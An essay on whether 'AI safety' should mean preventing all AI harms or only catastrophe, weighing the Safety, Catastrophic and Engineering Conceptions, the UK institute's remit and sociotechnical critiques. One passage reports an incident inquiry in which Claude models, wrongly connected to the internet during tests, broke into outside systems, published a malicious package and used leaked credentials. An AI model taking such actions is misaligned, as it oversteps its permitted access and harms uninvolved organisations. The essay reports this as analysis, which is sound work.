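# Should "AI safety" mean preventing all harm from AI, or preventing catastrophe?

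## The rival definitions and what depends on them

AI safety is the field of research and policy that deals with harm from artificial intelligence. People who work in it disagree about which harms it covers. Some count every harm AI causes, including biased decisions, loss of privacy and the spread of false information. Others centre the field on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on a very large scale, or on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Authors and laws set different thresholds for "catastrophic". People do not divide neatly into two camps. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes the wider debate over AI as one among "a range of competing voices and ideologies".

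### The British institute

The definition of "AI safety" can affect which risks a government tests for. In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI Safety Institute, a state body that would test new AI models. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) promised that it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) then set out four areas for early testing: capabilities that malicious people could misuse, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. Societal impacts included privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. However, the institute would look only at the most advanced AI, so a simple scoring formula in a benefits office would presumably have fallen outside its remit.

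On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the next government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but would study the most serious risks. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Those statements are hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, unless the institute had never given much weight to the part about bias.

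The new remit is narrower, but it still covers harms short of catastrophe. Kyle set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and named fraud and child sexual abuse among the crimes of concern. These crimes gravely harm their victims, but an ordinary fraud is not a civilisational disaster. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes a set of test questions seeking a model's help with crime, including how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. The agenda also covers cyberattacks, AI systems that escape human control, and the manipulation of people's opinions.

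Ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, in a letter that other programmes in the department, including a Fairness Innovation Challenge, dealt with bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, still said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether any plan to address such harms remained.

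A good deal of money and access depends on the AI Security Institute's remit. The institute puts its funding at £66 million a year and its grants to outside researchers at more than £15 million. It also has priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion, and companies let it test leading models before release.

The boundary of a research field is looser than the remit of one institute because no minister sets it, but it still has effects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, a philosophical paper on how to define the field, say that it influences what researchers read, who they collaborate with, how they judge one another's work, and whom politicians and the public treat as experts. They expect these effects to grow as a field gains its own journals, conferences, funding bodies and university departments. They base this on general work in the sociology of academic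 disciplines, and do not measure how much the boundary of AI safety in particular has changed any of these things.

### Where the term came from

David Krueger is an AI researcher who works on existential risk and was a founding research director of the British institute. He says people who feared that AI could destroy humanity adopted the label "AI safety" around 2015, partly to make their concern respectable. The label also covered ordinary accidents, such as self-driving car crashes, which nobody thought it odd to study. As the label caught on, researchers with no particular interest in extinction began to call themselves safety researchers. Krueger recalls that the institute's other research director accepted the label "AI safety" but not "AI existential safety". Some researchers had popularised "existential safety" to resist this dilution, using it only for work aimed at existential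 risk.

The meaning of "alignment" has also shifted. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger explains that the word first referred to the hard technical problem of building an AI system whose goals match a person's so well that the person can safely delegate to it. GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, could translate or answer questions, but only for users who knew how to phrase the input, because its developers had trained it only to continue text. Making such models follow instructions became a commercial task, and "alignment" came to mean roughly getting them to do what people want. Others used the word for the whole effort to prevent disaster. Krueger objects to that use because an AI system could perfectly serve the wishes of a company or a would-be dictator and still contribute to a catastrophe. Meanwhile, Krueger says, "AI safety" has drifted back to being shorthand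 for existential safety, though it still covers a larger set of concerns.

This is one participant's recollection, and the part about motives is hard to check. But there is also a paper from the period, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). It discusses accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poor design of AI systems, and notes that public discussions often used "AI safety" for the work of reducing accident risk. Its running example is an office cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or switch off its own vision if its designers reward it for seeing no mess. The paper argues that such problems can be discussed without bringing in superintelligent machines, and that bringing them in could lead to needless speculation.

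So the text does show the widening that Krueger describes, but the researchers publicly gave a different motive. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that concerns about AI needed grounding in real machine learning research. Researchers can want both precision and respectability, and Amodei and colleagues did expect their work to be useful against long-term risks as well as short-term ones.

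Politicians later broadened the term further. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) quotes a speech of 1 November 2023 in which US Vice President Kamala Harris asked for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities.

Much of that spectrum already had its own researchers. AI ethics research, often called FATE or FAccT, deals with fairness, accountability, transparency and AI's present social effects. Its subjects include algorithms that discriminate, the use of artists' work as training data without their consent, and the concentration of power in private companies. Amodei and colleagues listed fairness and privacy as "related problems" and supported work on them, but did not take them up. Krueger describes AI ethics and the study of ordinary accidents as almost entirely separate fields, even though people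 concerned with extinction used to call both "short-term safety".

### Three conceptions

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give names to three views of what makes a piece of research AI safety research.

On the Safety Conception, research counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The size and timing of the harm do not matter, nor does the researcher's method, so the field includes both a study of hate speech in chatbot output and a theoretical paper on superintelligent agents. Because the definition covers development, it also includes work on harms that occur before anyone uses a system, such as environmental damage from training it or poor treatment of the workers who process its data.

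This definition is broad, but it does not cover all of AI ethics. Some ethicists ask whether an authority has the right to decide people's cases by algorithm at all, or argue that people are owed an explanation even when it prevents no harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place such questions about legitimacy and transparency outside AI safety, along with work that aims at a benefit, such as new forms of political representation.

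The Catastrophic Conception is the view that AI safety exclusively or primarily concerns catastrophic harms from future AI systems. Research on biased hiring software is outside the field if it concerns only catastrophe, and at the margin if it primarily does. The definition also restricts the field by both the size of the harm and when the system is built, and a harm can meet one restriction but not the other. For example, an attack on a power grid using a model already on the market could do very large harm, but the model would not be a future system. Critics of the view gave it its name, and researchers who centre the field on catastrophe define AI safety in several ways.

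Under the Engineering Conception, work is AI safety to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. Safety engineers look for ways a system can do harm, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend changes that lower the total risk. Many people think AI developers could learn from them. The Engineering Conception goes further by using these methods to decide what counts as AI safety. It includes checking how a model handles inputs unlike its training data, but excludes arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power and proposals to license large models, even if they would help avert a disaster.

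Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the Safety Conception, arguing that it best explains what unites existing research and would do the most to reduce harm.

### Which harms, and which causes and methods

These views can differ on which harms count as the field's business, and also on which causes of harm and which methods of studying them count. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the other, so arranging the views on a single line from broad to narrow conflates the two.

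| Definition | Which harms count | Which causes and methods count |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | Any harm, present or future | Any cause in the development or deployment of AI; any method |
| Catastrophic Conception | Only or mainly catastrophic harms from future systems | No restriction |
| Engineering Conception | No restriction | Only the methods of safety engineering |
| Accidents, in Amodei and colleagues | Any unintended harm, down to a broken vase | Faults in design and training; deliberate misuse is a related problem |

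The 2016 accident definition shows why placing the definitions on a line from broad to narrow is misleading. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite it as a sign that something like the Safety Conception is common among researchers. The two cover similar harms but differ on which causes count. If a criminal uses a well-built model to break into a bank, the Safety Conception covers the harm, but the 2016 definition doesn't count it as an accident.

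Critics of a narrow field challenge different columns of the table. Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025), in *Risk of What?*, report that for decades system safety, a branch of engineering, meant reducing the risk of physical harm to people, property and the environment, and that governments and researchers now want it to cover the ways in which AI reinforces systemic harms. This would expand the list of harms. It also means that anyone who adopts the Engineering Conception has to decide whether to adopt the older engineers' idea of harm along with their methods. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) focuses on causes. It matches three of the 2016 problems to real cases and looks for difficulties that the original framework left out. This is close to a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people, institutions and incentives around it. Someone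 who cares only about extinction could consistently adopt that approach if they thought competition between companies was a likelier cause of disaster than a badly chosen objective.

The views can also overlap in a single project. The AI Security Institute borrows fault tree analysis from the nuclear and aviation industries to map the ways an autonomous system might cause a catastrophe. The analyst starts from the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. The project thus applies a method that the Engineering Conception requires to a harm that the Catastrophic Conception puts at the centre.

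Over 100 experts prepare the International AI Safety Report, with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and it is the closest thing to an official survey of the subject. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only general-purpose AI, and only its "emerging risks", defined as those "that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". According to a footnote, this scope is narrower than that of the 2025 report, which also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

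The report has narrowed the harms it covers, selecting them more for novelty and uncertainty than for size. It includes biological weapons and loss of control. It also includes scams, non-consensual intimate images, bad advice from unreliable systems, lost jobs, and loneliness among some users of companion apps. The Catastrophic Conception would treat most of these as peripheral. The report's contents also do not fit its stated rule very well. Bengio and colleagues say they concentrate on issues that remain particularly uncertain, yet they count harms from AI-generated media among the risks with robust evidence.

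Although the report dropped bias, it covers a wide range of causes and methods, not only technical ones. The causes include malicious use, malfunctions, and effects of widespread adoption that arise without malicious intent or faulty software. Its chapters on managing risk cover companies' incentives to withhold information and the pressure to put speed first, as well as measures outside AI labs, such as strengthening critical infrastructure.

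Neither Kyle nor Bengio and colleagues deny that bias is a safety matter. Kyle assigned it to other programmes in the department, and Bengio and colleagues present their report as a complement to broader assessments, including that of a United Nations scientific panel. An institution can limit its own work in this way without taking a position on how to define the field. Whether the harms it sets aside get attention then depends on other bodies, so Birtwistle's doubt about the British arrangement still applies.

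## The argument for defining AI safety by harm

A government or an expert panel can leave bias to someone else without saying what AI safety is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do take a position. They defend the Safety Conception, and they want people who study social harms to work much more closely with people who study catastrophe. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI safety researchers often define their field by harm, but in practice many of them treat it as something narrower.
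2. Nobody has to accept current usage, so it makes sense to ask which definition would be best to have.
3. A good definition should (A) explain what unites the research that people already regard as central to AI safety, and (B) help to reduce harm from AI.
4. The Safety Conception does (A) better than the Catastrophic Conception, the Engineering Conception or any other rival.
5. The Safety Conception also does (B) better than any rival.

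### What researchers say and what they do

Step 1 relies on the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between manifest and operative concepts. A group's manifest concept is the one its members think they are applying when they use a word, and their operative concept is the one that determines how they apply it. For example, hospital staff might sincerely say that they treat patients in order of need, when in fact they first treat whoever complains loudest.

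Harding and Kirk-Giannini think something similar has happened in AI safety. They cite Wikipedia's AI safety article, which defined the field by accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then added that it was particularly concerned with existential risk. They also cite a 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that emphasized "long-term and long-tail risks". D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's (2025) review of approaches to safety, *Artificial Intelligence*, may be another example. It defines the field by harm, but the approaches in its abstract are mostly ways to align, supervise or shut down powerful systems. That may not mean much, since a review can't cover everything.

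Most of this evidence consists of further statements about the field. It shows that people define AI safety in two ways, sometimes in the same document, but it is weaker evidence of what they do, such as whose work they fund and cite. Co-authorship records are more direct evidence of that.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that the argument applies to any attempt to set up a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever it is called. Relabelling the narrower work "existential safety" would therefore not satisfy them if the new label came with its own journals and experts.

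### Choosing a definition for a purpose

Steps 2 and 3 use conceptual engineering, in which philosophers ask which concept it would be best to have, rather than which one people now use. Some do this to get better explanations. Andy Clark and David Chalmers, for example, argued in 1998 that mental states can extend beyond the brain. Others have practical aims, such as feminist philosophers who construct accounts of gender meant to help free people from oppression. Purpose (A) is explanatory and purpose (B) is practical.

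Harding and Kirk-Giannini are proposing a change in what "AI safety" means, so it is no objection that most people in the field use "safety" to mean preventing catastrophe. Purpose (A) still limits how big the change can be, because a definition that dropped most of what people now call AI safety would define a different subject.

The argument also depends on the choice of purposes. Purpose (B) makes total harm from AI the standard for every definition, and that harm is already the subject of the Safety Conception. Someone who thought the field existed to prevent extinction would choose a different purpose and might reach a different definition. But the argument isn't circular, because someone who cares about all harm could still want a narrow field if they thought that catastrophes made up most of the preventable harm and that a narrow field would prevent more of them.

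### Five test projects

Here are five example projects. An interpretability researcher examines the internal computations of a current language model to learn how it produces answers. A philosopher argues that intelligent agents would tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. A statistician tests whether a lender's software rejects applicants of one race more often than equally creditworthy applicants of another. A policy analyst proposes that developers should need a licence to train very large models. A company investigates why its AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests.

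| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability study | In, if it aims to reduce harm | In only if it aims at catastrophe from future models | In, if it helps to find or analyse hazards |
| Argument that agents seek power | In | In | Out |
| Test for biased lending | In | Out, or at the margin | In, if it uses engineers' methods |
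| Licensing proposal | In | In, if it aims at catastrophe from future models | Out |
| Inquiry into the break-ins | In | Out, read strictly | In |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini base their case against the Catastrophic Conception on work like the interpretability study. Most technical research in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods have no special connection with catastrophe. Small and large harms can also share a cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both, and a definition that separates these problems obscures their shared cause.

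A defender of the Catastrophic Conception can reply that the interpretability study belongs in the field if its results will help with dangerous future models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that this requires the extra assumption that lessons from present models will carry over. Two teams could run the same experiments, and only the team that framed its paper around future systems would count as doing safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping. However, the Safety Conception also classifies research by its aim. If one team studies a model to prevent harm and another runs the same study out of curiosity, only the first is doing AI safety. Research is still harder to justify as safety work under the Catastrophic Conception, because a link to present harm is easier to show than a link to a future disaster.

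They also claim that no broader definition would work as well, because including research unrelated to harm would leave the field with no unifying aim. But "making AI go well for people" is a unifying aim, though it would bring in a lot of research that hardly anyone now calls safety.

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were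 real, but found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

Read strictly, the Catastrophic Conception excludes this inquiry, both because the models already existed and because the harm fell far short of catastrophe. Yet people who worry about losing control of AI would want to study a system that attacks strangers' computers during a test. This is a good reason to drop the word "future" from the Catastrophic Conception, since people who worry about a future system's risks don't stop worrying once someone builds it.

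Even after this change, the field can still be restricted to catastrophic harm, because someone who centres it on catastrophe can value the inquiry as a warning about worse incidents to come. That again assumes that lessons from one model apply to the next, which may be only partly true. When Anthropic re-created the scenario in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%.

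### Does anyone hold the Engineering Conception?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against the Engineering Conception, saying that traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of harm from autonomous AI agents. Engineers can still apply old methods to this harm even if it is new, as the British institute does with its fault trees. The Engineering Conception's exclusion of the licensing proposal is harder to defend. If a licensing scheme would prevent more harm than an engineering project, ranking it lower seems arbitrary.

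It is less clear that the view has many supporters. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's main example is a Google DeepMind paper by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023). *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* proposes evaluating AI at three levels. For misinformation, evaluators would check whether a model makes false statements, whether the people using it are likely to believe them, and whether they affect public trust in shared sources of information.

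Weidinger and colleagues say that system safety inspired their approach, and that it could help coordinate research on ethical and safety risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini take this to mean that researchers on both kinds of risk belong to safety engineering. This goes further than Weidinger and colleagues, who say that the two groups are converging because their risks increasingly arise over similar timescales and from similar technology, and who recommend a mixture of methods that could include ethnographic studies. Fearnley and Habli (2025) repeat the stronger reading in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, where they report that the proposal would place AI safety research entirely within safety science.

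*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) takes another engineering approach that does not fit the Engineering Conception. It defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Habli wants the concept to be both "expansive and specific", covering social bias as well as physical accidents and building on the methods of safety-critical industries. The word "unacceptable" distinguishes this definition from the Safety Conception. Engineers seldom expect to remove all risk, so they ask how much is tolerable. Habli regards that as a social question that the people affected should help answer.

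### Would a broad field prevent more harm?

For purpose (B), Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In the Safe Scenario, researchers prioritise projects by how much harm they expect each one to prevent, and politicians consult experts for their knowledge of how to prevent harm. In the Catastrophic Scenario, researchers and politicians consider only catastrophic harm from future systems. In the Engineering Scenario, they consider all harms but favour engineering projects and engineers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the Safe Scenario should reduce harm the most because the other two automatically push aside some projects and people that could have helped.

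The argument is persuasive for a community that always picks the best projects, because such a community cannot do better by refusing to consider some of them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini build good ranking into the Safe Scenario. But the Safety Conception only determines which projects belong to the field, not how to rank them, so a real community could adopt it and still rank projects badly.

How much harm a field averts depends on how it divides its money, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a field has ten million pounds, and each million averts 10 units of harm if spent on preventing catastrophe and 2 if spent on other work. A narrow field spends everything on catastrophe and averts 100 units. A broad field that ranks projects perfectly does the same, but one that splits its money evenly averts only 60. If other work instead averts 10 units per million and preventing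 catastrophe averts 2, the narrow field averts 20, the evenly split field still averts 60, and the perfectly ranked broad field averts 100.

| Harm averted (invented numbers) | If catastrophe work averts more | If other work averts more |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow field | 100 | 20 |
| Broad field, even split | 60 | 60 |
| Broad field, perfect ranking | 100 | 100 |

Nobody knows which column applies. Let *p* be the probability that catastrophe work averts more, and let *q* be the share of its money that a broad field puts into whichever work averts more. With the same invented numbers, the narrow field averts an expected 20 + 80*p* units, and the broad field 20 + 80*q*. The broad field does better exactly when *q* is greater than *p*. Someone who is 90% sure that catastrophe work averts more should prefer a narrow field, unless a broad one would put over 90% of its money into the work that averts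 more. Someone who thinks the odds are even should prefer a broad field if it would put more than half its money there.

These sums are crude because they assume that the tenth million spent does as much good as the first, but a field that spent everything on one subject would probably run short of good projects. They also assume that work on one sort of harm does nothing to prevent the other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect researchers with broader expertise to have new ideas about the whole range of risks, including catastrophic ones, though they give little evidence for this. Both points favour a broad field.

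They also respond to the worry that catastrophe work would lose priority in a broad field. They say it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, and they think it should come first only in that case. They suspect that it does not prevent more, but they don't argue for this. Their answer assumes that the community would rank work accurately by the harm it prevents. Their own observation that technical work is much easier to do and to assess on existing systems is a reason to doubt this. A broad field that rewarded checkable results would tend to favour work on present harms, even if work on future harms prevented more.

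Another objection is that AI ethics researchers may already be doing the work that a narrow field leaves out, so narrowing AI safety need not reduce the total work on bias or privacy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could best reply that influence matters as well as money. If ministers who want advice on "AI safety" invite only people who study catastrophe, experts on bias will have little influence on that advice. This reply is weaker where a government already consults both groups. Fearnley and Habli see some value in keeping the fields distinct, because the distinction could help people assign responsibility, choose suitable methods and organise research.

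### What counts as harm

People who accept the Safety Conception can still disagree about whether biased lending is a safety problem, depending on what they count as harm. Fearnley and colleagues add psychological harm, which they define broadly as emotional or mental suffering or distress, to engineers' traditional concern with physical harm. They argue that safety methods can handle psychological harm, and give the example of a "bow-tie" diagram for a chatbot that produces abusive text. The analyst puts the event in the middle, causes such as poor monitoring on the left, and consequences such as distress on the right. Controls go in between, such as more testing to prevent the abuse and limits on use to reduce its effects.

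However, Fearnley and colleagues exclude systemic harms, meaning damage to whole communities or institutions, such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy. They argue that safety engineers cannot reliably estimate indirect, slow harms that depend on politics and culture. They also fear that including these harms would make the field overloaded and vague. They quote John Tasioulas, director of an AI ethics institute at Oxford, who complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that "safety" had come to include "pretty much all values under the sun". They would leave systemic harms to the wider project of ethical AI, which they consider to include safe AI.

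This boundary is hard to maintain. Fearnley and colleagues themselves say that people have probably suffered psychologically after faulty AI systems falsely accused them of debt or helped to put them in prison. Someone refused a loan because of their race may suffer too, in which case bias would count again, as a cause of distress. Their argument about methods could also exclude more than they intend, because the risk of extinction is at least as hard to estimate as the risk of discrimination.

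Fearnley and Habli compare recent usage of "safety" with engineers' older idea of it, and conclude that systemic injustice and existential risk are both later additions. They call this "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced for the gradual widening of the meanings of words such as "bullying" and "trauma". If they are right, neither side can claim the traditional meaning of "safety". One could object that extinction is physical harm on the largest possible scale, so the older idea always included it.

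The Safety Conception cannot settle these disputes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that safety research assumes an outcome is harmful and can be measured, and that work questioning these assumptions often falls outside the field. This keeps their definition simple, but it means that people who disagree about bias have to argue about the word "harm" instead of "safety".

### Questions that are not about harm

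Even if harm is understood broadly, Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition leaves out questions of legitimacy, transparency valued for its own sake, and questions of justice, such as what a lender owes to people it has already treated unfairly. It therefore excludes some work on telling rejected applicants what would have changed the decision, so that they can understand or challenge it, unless the work also aims to reduce harm.

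This exposes them to a version of their own objection that the Catastrophic Conception keeps knowledgeable people out of political discussion. In the Safe Scenario, politicians consult people about AI safety for their knowledge of how to prevent harm, which gives politicians no particular reason to consult an expert on legitimacy. They could reply that AI safety is only part of AI policy and that governments should consult experts on legitimacy about other parts. But someone who limits AI safety to preventing catastrophe can say the same about experts on bias.

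### Shared venues and merged teams

Harding and Kirk-Giannini end by proposing that researchers on social harms and researchers on catastrophe publish in the same places and present at the same conferences, and create new ones if existing ones cannot accommodate both. In their view, people who study toxic output should follow interpretability research, and people who study deception by AI systems should draw on work about misinformation. They also argue that funders should be open to projects that do not promise to reduce catastrophic risk, and that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

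Most of these changes do not require agreement on a definition. If the same training data lead a model to produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions, the people studying each problem have reason to read one another's papers, whatever they call their field. A shared definition does not require merged teams either. Cardiologists and psychiatrists both practise medicine, usually in separate departments. Merging the teams would also bring back the problem of ranking, because a company would have to divide one budget between testing its models for bias and keeping them under control. The merger would reduce harm only if the company divided that budget well.

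## The sociotechnical argument and the research record

A company could merge its ethics and safety teams and still treat every problem as a fault in its software. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, think a purely technical approach would leave many of the dangers of AI in place. Their July 2023 editorial in the journal Science, *AI safety on whose terms?*, argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of current and future AI. Governments and companies were then deciding which safety research to pay for. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models, and big AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

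### Method and values

Lazar and Nelson make a claim about method and a claim about values, and it is possible to accept either one without the other.

The claim about method is that the danger of an AI system depends partly on the institutions and incentives around it. For example, a chatbot that gives good medical advice in tests could still hurt patients if a hospital dismissed the staff who used to catch its mistakes. At a Stanford workshop in November 2023, Lazar said the best hope of setting goals such as "safety" was to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power relations (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*).

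The claim about values concerns which harms count. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Lazar and Nelson as saying that people use unrestrained advanced digital technologies to gain money and influence, which harms human rights, social justice and democracy. In their view, making such AI safe therefore "means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too." In May 2023, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) had already argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology, not from the technology itself.

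The word "only" makes the claim about method stronger than it needs to be, because some social harms have technical remedies. For example, an engineer can adjust a lending model until it treats equally creditworthy applicants of different races alike. The view that technical work is not enough by itself is easier to defend. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues for something close to this, saying that technical experts cannot replace people who study social systems because the origins, effects and remedies of AI harms are all sociotechnical. That does not imply that people who study social systems could do the technical work.

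One experiment presented at Stanford suggests that public involvement can change how a model behaves. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described a project in which a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a language model. The researchers trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. The two performed equally well, and the model trained on the public's rules was slightly less biased on a standard test. The result is modest and concerns how a company trains a model, not the institutions that use it.

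### Was safety always broad?

By 2024 some people were complaining that "AI safety" had come to cover too much, but Nelson told Albergotti that it had always been broad. Nelson's examples of safety problems included damage to young people's mental health, fraud against older people and surveillance of workers. In Nelson's account, academic researchers first worked out what safe algorithmic systems would require, and trust and safety teams at technology companies built on their work. The British institute then tried to narrow safety to technical problems with future advanced systems, while the US government kept the broad meaning in the speech by Kamala Harris that Chen quotes.

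This history is only partly convincing. The British institute's first plan included bias and privacy, so it was not as narrow as Nelson suggests. Albergotti gives a different history, in which a small group worried about catastrophe used the term for most of the previous decade, while people who studied bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields. Albergotti's account fits Krueger's recollections better.

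Both histories could be accurate. Nelson describes a long line of work on making algorithms safe, some of it done under the name "trust and safety", while Albergotti describes who used the phrase "AI safety". Research on social harm could be old and still have acquired that label late.

Nelson's preferred definition did have official support in the United States. A committee that advises the White House on AI recommended that the American safety institute treat AI safety as "an expansive field", according to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024).

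### Catastrophe is not only a technical problem

Some researchers who take catastrophe seriously agree with Lazar and Nelson about method. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) argues that no area of technical research, including technical AI safety, is certain to help humanity regardless of who uses it. An AI system that reliably obeys its user can help that user build a more dangerous system. Tools for understanding a model's internal workings can help developers build models faster, which may intensify a race between companies.

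One reader replied that research on obedience could do more good than harm on average, even if nobody knows who will apply it. This is plausible if the main danger is an AI system that nobody can direct, but less so if the main danger is the wrong people directing one.

Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger believes human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Yet Krueger begins a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety* by saying that safety is "not purely a technical problem". Part of the reason is that human oversight can put a company at a disadvantage. People checking an AI system's decisions may take weeks to discuss results that the system could act on in milliseconds, and a competitor might let its system act without those checks.

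Krueger also describes existential safety as a common good, meaning that everyone benefits from it but no company has enough reason to pay for it. Suppose a developer could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. That risk equals about 8,000 expected deaths, but almost all of the expected harm falls on people other than the developer. One such system would barely change humanity's prospects, but a million of them, if their risks were independent, would leave about a 37% chance of survival.

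Better alignment could even make this problem worse for a time. Nobody has much reason to deploy a system that hardly works, but as it improves, it becomes profitable before it becomes trustworthy. Krueger calls this the "ditch of danger", and thinks that technical researchers should do much more to support governance and that AI ethics researchers have relevant expertise that the safety community does not understand well.

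The AI researcher Stephen Casper goes further, arguing that alignment is enough for safety only if the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible, and if no catastrophe results from the combined effects of many systems and institutions. For example, nuclear reactors reliably produce energy and nuclear bombs reliably destroy cities, as their users want, but nuclear war is still possible. Casper wants the safety community to prioritize government capacity, transparency, accountability and preparation for disasters.

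Commenters on Casper's essay objected that good institutions would still need AI systems that someone could control or align. One compared alignment research to designing high-security laboratories for dangerous viruses. The commenter argued that the designs are not a waste of effort just because some scientists still study such viruses in less secure laboratories, since people are needed both to invent the precautions and to get laboratories to adopt them. Another commenter argued that aligned and very capable AI could help people solve coordination problems, so present institutions may be a poor guide to future difficulties.

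The laboratory comparison and the break-ins by Anthropic's models both count against Casper's claim, made in reply, that existing alignment methods are probably already good enough. The comparison does not refute Casper's other claim, that alignment is insufficient. In the break-ins, people had set up the tests badly, but the models then acted recklessly, and better conduct by either the people or the models could have prevented at least some of the damage.

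Someone can favor a sociotechnical approach to AI safety without wanting the term to cover a long list of harms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is about existential risk, yet it concludes that AI safety extends beyond technical alignment and that safeguards need testing in the social setting where people use them. People who define the field differently can also cooperate on sociotechnical work. Krueger and Kirk-Giannini, for example, both contributed to Curtis, Iyer and colleagues' (2025) *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*.

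### Who decides what counts as a risk

A sociotechnical method does not determine which harms to prevent. At the Stanford workshop, Shalaleh Rismani proposed using System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering technique. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid, map who or what controls each part of the system, and look for actions that could lead to those losses. The technique can cover managers and regulators as well as software, but somebody must first choose which losses to avoid.

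That is why the editorial's title includes the question "on whose terms?" Marie-Therese Png argued at the workshop that power affects what people recognise as a risk, and that companies and governments often leave people in poorer countries out of the assessment of AI systems. Okolo's *A new writing series* (2025) introduced commentaries on how countries outside the West define AI safety and question Western definitions of it.

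Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher at MIT, used a result from technical AI safety to argue for including more people. He and Simon Zhuang had proved that, under mild assumptions, if a system pursues only some of the things a person cares about and optimises for long enough, the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad for that person. This happens because the system sacrifices everything missing from its objective to get more of what the objective contains.

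Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the same mathematics applies if the missing items are the concerns of different people. Suppose a city programs its traffic lights only to reduce drivers' delays. Each extra second for cars comes out of pedestrians' crossing time, so the program keeps cutting that time until pedestrians cannot cross at all. They end up worse off than before, rather than just missing out on the benefits.

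The result assumes that the things people care about are independent of one another. That assumption would fail if, for example, angry pedestrians blocked the road, because the program would then have a reason to let them cross. Audience members noted that relaxing the assumption might avoid the conclusion. Still, the argument gives people who worry mainly about powerful optimising systems a reason of their own to consult more widely.

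Lazar and Nelson's concern with power also raises questions that a definition based on harm may leave out. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind told the workshop about focus groups in which members of four marginalised groups in the United States discussed how a language model should behave. Participants said the process made them feel empowered, but some in the audience doubted that a study run by a leading AI developer could make the resulting rules democratically legitimate. The discussion then turned to whether private companies should lead such processes at all.

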